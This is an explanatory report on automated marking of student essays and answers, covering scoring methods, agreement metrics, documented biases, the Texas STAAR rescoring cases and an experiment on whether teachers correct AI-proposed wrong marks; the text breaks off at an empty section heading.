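# Can teachers spot errors in automated marking? Explanations, automation bias and human checks

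## What do automated markers do, and what is a teacher asked to check?

Automated marking is the use of software to assign a mark, and often written feedback, to a student's open-ended answer or essay. IBM introduced test-scoring machines in the 1940s, according to *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For most of its history, machine scoring was used for multiple-choice questions, which can be marked entirely from an answer key. Essays and worked solutions have no such key. Schools, universities and exam bodies that let software mark them usually do so on the understanding that a teacher will catch its mistakes. How well a teacher can do that depends partly on what is settled before the checking starts, above all what the software can show besides a number and which scripts the teacher sees.

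### Three ways to produce a mark

The oldest kind of essay scorer uses features of the text that a program can measure, such as length, range of vocabulary, grammatical errors and readability. Developers choose the features and fit a statistical model to essays that humans have already marked, so that its marks approximate the human marks. The model then marks new essays using the same features. E-rater and IntelliMetric, two well-known early systems, worked like this, and *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) describes a recent version that uses word frequencies, readability and text complexity. Such a system can also show which features affected the marks most, either across all essays or in a single one. This is useful, but a teacher who learns that long sentences raised a mark still has to judge whether the essay's argument deserved it.

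Neural scorers don't use hand-picked features. Developers start with a language model such as DeBERTa, which converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. They then train the model further on human-marked essays until its outputs come close to the human marks. Nobody specifies which qualities of an essay should affect the mark, which is why people call these systems black boxes. Developers can add highlighting afterwards to show which words influenced a mark. Many trained scorers, feature-based or neural, can also output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the mark is to be right. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the marks given 90% confidence are right.

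Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need no stock of marked essays. The user writes a prompt containing instructions, the rubric (the written criteria and mark levels) and the student's essay, and the model returns a mark. Plasencia-Calaña's prompt told the model to act as an expert evaluator, and a second version added two example essays for each score. An LLM can also produce marks for each criterion and paragraphs of reasons, although those reasons may have had nothing to do with the mark. It typically gives no calibrated confidence score. In Plasencia-Calaña's comparison, the trained scorers were more accurate and the LLM gave richer explanations. However, she used GPT-4o-mini, partly for its low cost, so the accuracy result may well not hold for stronger models.

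A single prompt is also no longer the only way to use an LLM. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, split the marking of Singapore primary-school mathematics into a chain of separate LLM calls:

1. One call extracts the marking guidelines that apply to the question.
2. Another writes a step-by-step rubric from them and from the correct solution.
3. Two calls mark the student's answer independently, judging each step on its value, its unit and its format.
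4. If the two differ on any criterion, even when their totals agree, a further call picks one and cites the rubric step or guideline that decides it.
5. A last call looks for inconsistencies in everything above and attaches a tag of High or Low confidence.

The teacher therefore gets a mark, short reasons tied to the guidelines, and a hint about whether to look closer. Two of the three authors work for Geniebook, an education technology company, which is relevant when weighing their results.

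### Which scripts reach the teacher

In the most cautious arrangement, the teacher reviews every mark. Tian and colleagues piloted this with 19 teachers in Washington state, who set assessments on an AI platform, reviewed the feedback it generated, and returned their own feedback and grades. Students submitted 936 pieces of work. Only 13 teachers completed the survey, and two of the seven authors work for a company, Hensun Innovation, so the findings are suggestive at most. The teachers tended to like the comments as a first draft but distrust the scores. One reported that, on a ten-point assessment, the tool had marked some students out of 10 and others out of 20.

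Under full review, a teacher who reads each answer closely enough to form an independent view still does most of the work of marking. Uma and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers re-marked the original answers anyway and saved little time. If the teacher reads more quickly, the outcome depends more on the software.

The second arrangement therefore has the teacher review only flagged scripts, such as those with a Low tag. This saves time in proportion to the number of unflagged scripts, but a wrong mark with high confidence never reaches the teacher. Uma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 22% of wrong marks carried high confidence.

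The third option is to check a sample. Suppose software marks 1,000 scripts and gets 50 wrong, and a teacher checks 100 at random. About five of the wrong marks will be in the sample, and the other 45 will stand unless the result leads someone to re-mark the rest. The school can use the sample to estimate how often the software errs, but sampling does little to protect any particular student from a wrong mark.

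### How many teachers mark with AI

Marking is still one of the less common uses of AI in schools. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026 covered 9,408 teacher members in English state schools, of whom 76% used AI tools for day-to-day work and 7% used them for marking. Among secondary teachers, 10% used AI for marking, up from 6% a year earlier; among primary teachers, 5% did. A YouGov poll for Bett, an education technology show, had a similar result. It surveyed 1,033 teachers in June, according to Kenney's (2026) *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports the poll's figure for marking as 8%, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all teachers or only of those who use AI.

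American figures are more scattered. In April 2025, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 16% of more than 2,000 teachers graded with AI at least once a month. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports that 4% of 11,500 educators worldwide mentioned grading in a poll that TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials, ran for its 2026 report. A company's poll of this kind is weaker evidence than Gallup's. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that overall AI use among US teachers has levelled off, at 61% in 2025 and 62% in autumn 2026.

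The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* gives international figures from 2024. About a third of lower secondary teachers had used AI in the past year, and 26% of those, or roughly 9% of all lower secondary teachers, had used it to assess or grade. The OECD has since said that uptake has probably grown.

One survey's figure is far higher than the others, which range from 4% to 16%. Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers in England daily through an app, found in late 2025 that 46% of those who had used AI for schoolwork used it for marking, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*. Since only 12% had never used AI, that would be about 40% of all teachers. Wespieser adds that this use is "more limited in depth" and concludes that most AI use is outside marking, so the figure may include many teachers who have tried it once or twice.

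All of these figures count teachers who turn to AI themselves, so they leave out exam bodies that run their own scoring software. Not many teachers are told how to check what they receive. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% of the 2,069 US teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

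### What makes a mark wrong

Researchers can say that a teacher missed an error only if they know what the right mark was. This is hard to establish for open-ended work because human markers often disagree about the same essay, and Plasencia-Calaña notes that this casts doubt on human judgement as the standard of truth. Researchers therefore judge automated and reviewed marks against a reference mark, usually one agreed by expert human markers. For the 2,000 answers in Uma and colleagues' dataset, primary mathematics teachers marked each answer without seeing one another's marks, and a senior teacher with 15 years' experience verified the result.

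The same paper shows roughly how far ordinary marking departs from such a standard. The comparison marks came from teachers doing their regular work, who didn't know their accuracy would be studied. Their marks matched the reference marks on 97% of one-mark questions but only 72% of four-mark questions, and they gave marks to 60% of the four-mark answers that deserved none. The paper describes both sets of marks in very similar terms, as the work of two teachers and a senior colleague, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution. The questions were primary-school mathematics with written rules about units and fractions, so essay marking is unlikely to be more accurate.

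A teacher's disagreement with the software therefore does not prove that the software is wrong. The teacher has no reference mark to check against, only their own reading of the work, which can also be wrong.

The size of the error that matters is also a choice. On four-mark questions, Uma and colleagues' system gave exactly the reference mark 84% of the time and came within one mark of it 99.2% of the time. Its error rate is 16% if any difference counts and 0.8% if a one-mark difference is tolerable. (The paper's text puts the share of larger errors at 4%, which does not agree with its own table.)

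### What an agreement figure can hide

Developers seldom report errors one by one. The usual headline is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two markers that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In words:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers' marks) ÷ (average squared difference expected from pairing their marks at random)

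Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because differences are squared, one script four marks out counts as much as sixteen scripts one mark out. Uma and colleagues put the agreement between human markers in large US school programmes at 0.83 to 0.92, and cite a 2012 proposal that automated scoring in high-stakes tests should come within about 0.10 of the human figure.

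In this example, two systems each mark 100 answers to a four-mark question, with 20 answers at each reference mark from 0 to 4. If two sets of marks with this distribution were paired at random, the average squared difference would be 4. System A marks 96 answers exactly right, but gives zero to two perfect answers and full marks to two worthless ones. Its squared differences add up to 4 × 16 = 64, or 0.64 per answer, so its QWK is 1 − 0.64/4 = 0.84. System B is one mark out on 64 answers, with as many errors upwards as downwards between each pair of adjacent marks. Its squared differences also add up to 64, so its QWK is also 0.84.

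| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 96 | 36 |
| One mark out | 0 | 64 |
| Four marks out | 4 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The two systems have the same QWK score, which is within the range for human markers, but they leave a teacher with different jobs. With System A, the teacher has to find four entirely wrong marks among 96 good ones, while with System B almost two marks in three need a small correction. If System A had made only one pair of reversals, its QWK would have been 0.92, but two students would still have had entirely the wrong result.

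Comparing QWK across questions can also mislead. Uma and colleagues' system had a higher QWK on four-mark questions than on two-mark questions (0.955 against 0.944), but it gave exactly the right mark less often (84% against 93%). QWK compares the system's errors with the differences expected if marks were paired at random. Those differences are larger on a longer scale, where marks are more spread out, so a one-mark error lowers QWK less.

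### Measuring the teacher's check

QWK describes the software. Describing the check calls for a count of what the teacher did with right and wrong marks separately. An override is a teacher's decision to change the mark the system proposed. Suppose the software marks 100 scripts, 20 of them wrongly, and a teacher reviews them all:

| | Automated mark wrong | Automated mark right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
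| Teacher overrides | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Teacher keeps | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong automated marks that the teacher overrides, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of correct marks that the teacher keeps, here 76 out of 80, or 95%. The eight wrong marks the teacher kept are cases of over-reliance, and the four correct marks the teacher changed are cases of under-reliance.

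The likelihood ratio of an override is sensitivity divided by (1 minus specificity), or 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. It is the factor by which an override raises the odds that the automated mark was wrong. Before the review, the odds that a script's mark was wrong were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Among overridden scripts they are 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is 12 times as high. A teacher who overrode marks at random would have a ratio of 1.

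Whether the review helps also depends on the software. The more accurate it is, the better the teacher has to be at telling wrong marks from right ones. At best, if every override of a wrong mark matches the reference mark, this teacher reduces the number of wrong marks from 20 to 12. With better software that gets only 5 marks in 100 wrong, the same teacher corrects three of them but spoils about five of the 95 right ones, leaving about seven wrong. For the review to reduce the number of wrong marks, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds that a mark was right before the review, which are 4 in the first case and 19 in the second. This count ignores the size of the errors, and correcting one four-mark error may outweigh introducing a few one-mark errors.

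Under selective review, a wrong mark must be flagged before the teacher can override it. If 78% of wrong marks are flagged and the teacher overrides 60% of those, the teacher overrides about 47% of all wrong marks.

### Noticing, knowing why, and changing the mark

A teacher who corrects a mark has noticed that it is wrong and is willing to change it, but may not understand why it is wrong.

Some marking errors are easy to notice. A teacher can see that a mark out of 20 is wrong on a ten-point assessment without looking at the student's work. A mismatch between the comments and the mark can sometimes reveal an error too. In Tian and colleagues' pilot, students asked their English teacher why their feedback was so positive and their score so low. But if a mark is plausible and two points too generous, a teacher can only find the error by reading the answer properly.

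Knowing why a mark was given matters because a mark can be right for the wrong reason. When Uma and colleagues watched teachers mark aloud, two teachers each took one mark off the same answer, so their totals matched. One deducted it for a missing unit, the other for both the missing unit and the way the student had written the answer. When another student's answer included the unit but was still badly presented, the first teacher gave it full marks, which a senior colleague ruled wrong. An automated marker can also misread the rubric and still give the right total, and a teacher who checks only totals will not find the error until a later student gets the wrong mark.

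A teacher who suspects that a mark is wrong may still be unwilling to change it, because they lack time or confidence or would have to defend the change. Automation bias and anchoring can also affect the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's own estimate towards a number already seen, whether a machine or a person supplied it. For example, a teacher who would otherwise have given 9 out of 10 might give 7 after seeing an automated mark of 6.

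That teacher's case also shows a limit of the table above. The table counts the change from 6 to 7 as a successful override of a wrong mark, although the student is still two marks short. It also counts a teacher who noticed the error but said nothing as a failure, the same as one who missed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record the final mark and the teacher's reasons, and ideally the mark the teacher would have given without seeing the automated one.

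## What errors do automated markers make, and how have they come to light?

Some marking errors are visible to anyone who reads a student's answer beside its mark. Others show up only when someone compares many scripts. Most examiners would call it ordinary disagreement if one essay worth 72 got 67, but software that takes five marks off every strong essay in a year group has a fault. In British universities, where a First usually starts at 70, that fault changes degree results.

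| Error | Visible in one script? | What someone has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step marked wrong | Yes | The step and the mark for it |
| A misread rubric | Yes, with effort | The rubric, the answer and the mark for each criterion |
| A technical failure | Usually | The mark and the scale, or the mark and a quick reading of the answer |
| Marks bunched in the middle | No | Automated and human marks for strong, average and weak work |
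| Credit for length and fluency | No | Automated and human marks for long and short, or polished and plain, answers |
| Lower marks for one group of students | No | Automated and human marks for work of the same quality from different groups |

The two kinds of error can overlap. When a clumsily worded but correct answer loses a mark, a teacher could catch the error in that script, but couldn't tell from that script alone that the software makes this error more often with clumsy writers than with fluent ones.

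### Errors a teacher could see in one script

Suppose a question asks for the area of a rectangle measuring 0.5 m by 40 cm, and the mark scheme gives 0.2 m². A student converts everything to centimetres and answers 2,000 cm², which is the same area. Software that looks for the number 0.2 might give no marks. A teacher who follows the working will see the software's mistake.

A misread rubric takes longer to find because the total can still look right. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria, then combined each essay's marks into an overall mark. The rubric allowed only certain marks, such as 58, 62 and 65. ChatGPT occasionally gave a mark that wasn't allowed, and the researchers told it to mark that criterion again. A teacher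 who knows the rubric would spot such a mark at once.

The larger errors were marks that the scale allowed. The software's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human marks to 21 above them. On one criterion, the essay's organisation, they ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall mark.

Technical failures, such as the wrong scale in Tian and colleagues' pilot, are often the easiest errors to see, but some produce plausible marks. For example, software that received only the first half of an essay might give it 55 when the whole essay deserved 68.

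### Marks bunched in the middle

For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a team led from the University of Cambridge had three LLMs (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology essays from three universities. The essays came from 125 student volunteers, who had submitted them for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. The team compared the LLMs' marks with the moderated marks the essays had received at the time.

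The team tried 27 versions of the prompt for each model on a fifth of the essays. Some versions included little more than a statement that the model was an experienced examiner, while the fullest included the rubric, the usual distribution of marks and an instruction to counteract bias. The team then used each model's best prompt on all 761 essays and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. Because the results include the essays used to choose the prompts, they may slightly overstate the software's accuracy.

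| University | Essays | Same degree class as examiners | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The software and the examiners chose the same degree class for about 44% of the 761 essays. According to OpRaise, the Cambridge QWK is close to what two human markers would reach, and the other two are below that level.

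On average, every model gave several marks less than the examiners to essays they had marked at 75, and several marks more to essays they had marked at 50. The models' average marks matched the examiners' in the high 50s and low 60s. None of the prompts fixed this, and neither did combining the models. An error of a few marks is harmless in the middle of a class, but the errors were largest for the essays whose marks determine who gets a First and who fails.

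Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker. Suppose two examiners both give an average of 62, spread their marks equally widely, and have marks that correlate at 0.6. If the first examiner gives a group of essays 77, which is 15 above average, the second will give them 62 + 0.6 × 15 = 71 on average, because some of those 77s were generous. The gap comes from selecting essays by one examiner's imperfect marks, not from the second examiner bunching marks together.

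The spread of the marks is therefore better evidence. OpRaise measured it with a score that would be 1 if the software spread its marks as widely as the examiners did. The scores ranged from 0.47, for Gemini on the Cambridge essays, to 0.82, for Claude on the Nottingham ones. Marks from a very consistent marker will be somewhat less spread out than marks from an erratic one, so 0.82 may be harmless. But if the score is a ratio of standard deviations, random error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in the examiners' marks to explain 0.47. That is hard to believe, so the bunching is probably real.

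The same pattern was stronger in the bioscience essays. In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, the software would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked 80. This probably overstates the problem, because only one academic had marked each essay and the researchers deliberately picked essays from across the range of human marks, which brings in more of the academics' own misjudgements at either end. Even so, software that gives nearly the same mark to a bare pass and an outstanding essay is of little use for distinguishing them.

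How the researchers ran the software also affected the marks. They tried four arrangements:

- With only the rubric and the essay, GPT-4o's average overall mark was close to the human average of 66, and GPT-5.1 Instant's was 3.6 lower.
- With the same information but all the essays entered one after another in a single chat, both versions averaged about 7 marks above the humans and bunched their marks most.
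- With human marks added as a guide, or human marks and feedback, the averages were mostly 2 to 5 above the human one, and the marks were still bunched.

Kay and colleagues suspect that the software gave higher marks as the chat went on, but they did not test whether later essays scored higher. A teacher who pastes a class set into one chat would be using the second arrangement, and could not detect the effect by looking at any single script.

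GPT-4o was the current ChatGPT model when Kay and colleagues began, but ChatGPT 5.5 was current when they submitted the paper. The bunching persisted from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the later OpenAI model in OpRaise's test. Neither team tested a model newer than GPT-5.4, and OpRaise warns that its figures hold only for the models it used.

Running the software again does not expose the problem either. When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more than with the examiners, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models. A university that used one of these models to check another would mostly find that they agreed, including on the marks they both got wrong.

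### Credit for fluency, and lower marks for weaker language

OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary and more links between ideas. The effects were small, with vocabulary the strongest. This looks like an error because the examiners' marks for the same essays were almost unrelated to these features. Without that comparison, the association would prove little, since good essays often have these features.

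Other models don't necessarily over-reward length. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 39,700 essays from three public collections. For the best of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, they measured the correlation between marks and word count. On American school essays with a single overall mark, it was 0.47 for the model and 0.71 for the human markers, so the humans rewarded length more. On essays by students still learning English, it was 0.33 for the model and 0.18 for the humans. In the third collection there was hardly any difference. To find out whether its software over-rewards length, a school therefore has to compare the software's marks with human marks on its own students' work.

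The opposite error is to take marks away from students who understand the subject but express it poorly. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, examined this with 116 short answers by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why, when two astronauts' radio fails, one can't hear the other shout until their helmets touch. An expert marked each answer from 0 to 2 for physics and separately from 0 to 4 for language, counting vocabulary and sentence structure but not spelling. A second expert re-marked about a third of the answers and agreed closely on both scales.

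Feser and Tschisgale then compared the physics marks with those of eleven automated scorers. Nine were trained on human-marked answers, and two were LLMs (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) given the expert's marking scheme in the prompt. Each scorer's marks matched the expert's on 67% to 78% of the answers. The analysis took account of the physics mark, because an answer that deserves 0 can't be marked too low and one that deserves 2 can't be marked too high.

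For all eleven scorers, weaker language was associated with higher odds of a physics mark that was too low. Each one-point drop in the language score multiplied those odds by between 1.3 and 3.9, depending on the scorer. If a scorer under-marked 10% of answers at one language score, it would under-mark between 13% and 30% of answers one point lower. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eleven scorers. All eleven marked the same 116 answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven separate studies would be. Good language did not consistently lead to physics marks that were too high.

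Feser and Tschisgale argue that multilingual and international students have the most to lose. This is plausible but goes beyond their data, which cover the language of the answers and not the students' backgrounds. They also cite earlier research in which science teachers made the same mistake when marking without software. A teacher who reviews one of these low marks may therefore be misled by the same wording and agree with the mark.

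Kucia and colleagues found a related problem in the essays by English learners. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar and conventions about one point lower than the human markers did, but how well the essay held together only 0.1 lower. The prompts contained no information about the writers, and human markers may have made allowances for learners. Here too, each mark is easy to defend on its own, because 2 for grammar seems as reasonable as 3 for an essay with several grammatical mistakes. To spot the problem, a teacher would have to notice that nearly every essay in the pile had lost a point for grammar.

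### How many scripts it takes for a bias to show

Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect a bias of this kind. They started with five essays, compared the model's marks with the human ones, and used 10,000 random resamples to estimate a 95% range for the average difference. If the range included zero, the model might not be biased, so they kept adding five more essays and repeating the calculation until the range excluded zero. They did this for 200 combinations of model, prompt, criterion and set of essays.

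| Collection | Combinations | Median essays needed | Enough for about 90% of combinations | Most needed | Bias never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: American school essays, one overall mark | 20 | 10 | 176 | 1,460 | 0 |
| ELLIPSE: essays by English learners, six criteria | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| DREsS: essays in English as a foreign language, three criteria | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 | 2 |

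The enormous range follows from the arithmetic. Roughly,

essays needed ≈ (1.96 × variation in the errors ÷ average error)²

where the variation is the standard deviation of the errors from one essay to the next. Suppose it is 0.8 of a mark. If the software is a whole mark too harsh on average, the formula gives fewer than five essays. If it is 0.05 of a mark too harsh, the formula gives almost 1,000. Kucia and colleagues' results fit this. Llama's one-point harshness on grammar showed up with five essays. Its average error on the American school essays, with the full rubric in the prompt, was only 0.05, and detecting that took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

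The small numbers are probably too optimistic. The procedure started with five essays, so it could not return a lower number, and ranges estimated from five essays tend to be too narrow. It also retested for bias each time it added essays and stopped at the first positive result, which makes false alarms more likely. The study used older, freely available models and did not include GPT-5 or Claude.

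Still, a teacher has a reasonable chance of spotting a bias that is large and affects every student. For example, she could mark ten scripts herself before looking at the automated marks and find that the software is a full mark too harsh. Kucia and colleagues suggest that users measure such an offset with a small sample and then correct for it.

However, an average can hide errors that are concentrated in certain kinds of script. If the software gives the weaker half of a class five marks too many and the stronger half five too few, the average error is zero however many scripts a teacher marks. She would have to average the errors for strong and weak work separately. To find a bias against one group of students, she would need enough scripts from that group and from the others, and four multilingual students in a class of 30 are too few. An exam body with thousands of scripts could find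 such a bias if it had human marks for enough of them and checked for it.

### Errors that came to light in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025, a Massachusetts teacher reportedly noticed an error in the scoring of state-test essays when she read her own pupils' work. If so, she found it by comparing the scores with the essays, apparently without using any explanation of the scores. This kind of error is visible in a single essay, so a class teacher who has both the essay and its score is well placed to catch it.

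The Texas case is larger and harder to interpret. Since December 2023 the state has used an automated engine to score written answers in its tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Knight's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* described the design at the outset. The developers trained the engine on 3,000 answers that humans had already scored in two rounds. Humans would re-mark a quarter of the answers the engine scored, along with those on which its confidence was low and those that contained slang or were not in English. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

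School superintendents raised the alarm after looking at overall results. The Lewisville superintendent told NBC DFW that more students were getting zero on the open-ended questions, and the Dallas superintendent said that 45% to 50% of students there had scored zero, depending on the grade. The agency gave other reasons for the low scores, including the large number of students retaking the test. Weaker candidates and an overly harsh scoring engine would both produce more zeros, so someone has to read the essays to find the cause.

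Texas school districts can ask for humans to rescore STAAR tests. They made 64,489 requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). More than 13,300 scores went up, or about 21% of those requests. In 2025, the share was 28% with some requests still under review, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

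Rachel White, a professor of educational leadership quoted by KSAT, took the increase in requests as a sign that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed it to districts learning that they could ask. Both explanations may be right, and the number of requests can't show how much each contributed.

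The 21% is not the engine's error rate, because districts choose which tests to send. A district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, so it has good reason to pick the likeliest cases and those where another point matters most. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) shows how differently districts went about it:

- Northside used its own modelling to choose campuses and sent 60 tests from one of them. Three moved up a performance level.
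- Somerset sent four tests, and three scores rose.
- Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent 597. Scores rose on 29% of its reading tests for grades 3 to 8, but on only 8% of its high-school English tests.
- North East sent none, having concluded that rescoring would not improve its scores or ratings.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when the student is within one point of the next performance level. This affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in Northside, and Somerset found that most of the answers its schools had flagged had already been rescored. The agency had therefore already rescored many of the cases most worth contesting, which may be one reason why the share of successful requests fell between 2025 and 2026.

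Another distortion comes from the rule that rescoring can raise a score but never lower it. Requests therefore don't reveal essays that the engine marked too generously. The rule also means that chance disagreements between markers show up only as increases. If all the original scores were fair and a second marker disagreed with 30% of them, half upwards and half downwards, rescoring would raise 15% of the scores and lower none. Some of the 13,300 increases probably arose this way, but nobody can say how many without knowing how often two human markers in Texas disagree.

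Scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests, a much smaller figure that supporters of the system can cite. This is not an error rate either, because it counts every uncontested answer as correct. To estimate how often the engine errs, the state would need to have humans re-mark a random sample of answers without seeing the engine's scores, then count the differences in both directions.

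Human scorers in the same system also made thousands of errors. Computers had given 58% of the corrected scores and humans 42%, or roughly 7,700 and 5,600. Since computers score about three-quarters of written answers, corrections were more common among human scores than one would expect if both were equally accurate and equally likely to be contested. The human scorers may have been less accurate, but they also get the answers on which the engine has low confidence, which are probably harder to mark. A breakdown of all the requests by type of scorer would help, but the published figures cover only the scores that rose.

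The corrections often mattered to students. Dallas sent in 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson High School for rescoring in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing it, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. Schools gain too, because the state uses the results to rate them. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that the Arlington district appealed writing scores that it thought were too low and that only the automated system had given. Six schools' letter grades rose after the appeal, and 38 more schools gained points.

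The districts' accounts describe people working from scores, essays and their own statistical models. None mentions an explanation of why the engine gave a particular score. Without one, a school can argue that an essay deserved a higher score, but it can't tell whether the engine misapplied the rubric, undervalued plain language or merely differed on a borderline essay.

Texas also corrected a separate set of scores in 2026, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported, after content experts re-marked answers in which students type a number, word or short phrase. The agency said its automated scoring engine had graded none of these answers. Scores rose on some 27,000 of more than 1.6 million tests, or about 1.7%. The experts found the errors in a systematic annual review, so the corrections did not depend on a school suspecting a mistake and risking $50 to prove it.

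## Do teachers correct a wrong mark when an AI proposed it?

The Texas districts that asked for rescoring already suspected that some scores were wrong. Teachers who routinely review automated marks usually have no such warning, and they may treat a wrong mark differently because software proposed it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested for this difference by showing teachers the same wrong mark under different labels. They describe their experiment as the first on whether teachers can spot and correct wrong marks that carry an AI label.

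### One wrong mark under two labels

The 1,339 participants taught in ordinary day schools across Greece and completed an online survey, typically in about seven minutes. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek) with five student answers, a list showing whether each answer was correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

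The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the mark and the direction of the error. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2.

Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far this was from the fair mark and called the distance the grading fairness gap. A teacher who kept the 5, for example, has a gap of 3.

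| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had proposed it. When it was too lenient, the researchers detected no such difference. But the interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so teachers may defer to lenient AI marks too.

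The claim that the direction of the error matters rests on the 0.41 difference between +0.30 and −0.11. Goulas and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant in a model that combined all the teachers. In a rough calculation from the intervals in the table, which treats the harsh and lenient groups as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The groups included teachers from the same counties, which may explain why the two results differ. The evidence that direction matters still looks weaker than the evidence that the AI label made teachers correct harsh marks less.

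### How large the effect is

According to the abstract, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is the adjusted difference (0.30) divided by the average gap under the colleague label (1.38). The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%.

The adjusted figure accounts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and several other characteristics. This is normal, but random assignment already makes the groups similar on average, so one wouldn't expect the adjustment to increase the estimate by half. (Adjusting for subject and county alone gave 0.26.) The raw difference is well inside the adjusted interval, so the two figures don't conflict. The AI label probably lowered the student's mark by about 0.2 or 0.3 out of 10.

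The result also held when the researchers let marks above and below the fair mark offset each other, when they left out teachers who overshot the fair mark, and when they moved the fair mark up or down by one point.

More worryingly, the gaps in the table were large under both labels. The suggested mark was three points out. If nobody overshot the fair mark, teachers left 46% of the harsh error in place under the colleague label and 53% under the AI label. For the lenient error, the shares were 64% and 60%. The gaps were largest for lenient marks, which received much less attention because the label made no detectable difference to them.

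A marker that gives 5 both to work worth 8 and to work worth 2 is an extreme case of the bunching that OpRaise and Kay and colleagues found in LLM marks. On the same assumption, teachers who saw the AI label gave the strong work about 6.4 on average and the weak work about 3.8, a gap of 2.6 points when it should have been 6. Teachers who saw the colleague label did hardly better, with a gap of 2.7.

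### How many teachers changed the mark

The average gap doesn't show how many teachers overrode the 5. Suppose 100 teachers see the harsh mark. If 46 keep it and 54 change it to 8, the average gap is 1.38. The gap is nearly the same if all 100 change it to about 6.6. Sensitivity is 54% in the first case and 100% in the second, even though every student in the second case is still more than a mark short.

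Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the finding as a substantial reduction in the likelihood of correction, and Goulas and colleagues use similar language in their summary. That may be right, but an average distance doesn't show how many teachers corrected the mark. If every teacher either kept the 5 or gave an 8, the AI label would have led about 7 more teachers in 100 to keep the wrong mark, or 10 by the adjusted estimate. If most teachers made partial corrections, the label may instead have made those corrections slightly smaller.

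The teachers never saw a right mark that they could have kept, so the experiment didn't measure specificity, the share of right marks they would leave unchanged. A teacher who distrusts software and changes every mark would have looked vigilant. Without specificity we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these teachers' overrides would reduce the number of wrong marks in a pile.

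### Without a suggested mark

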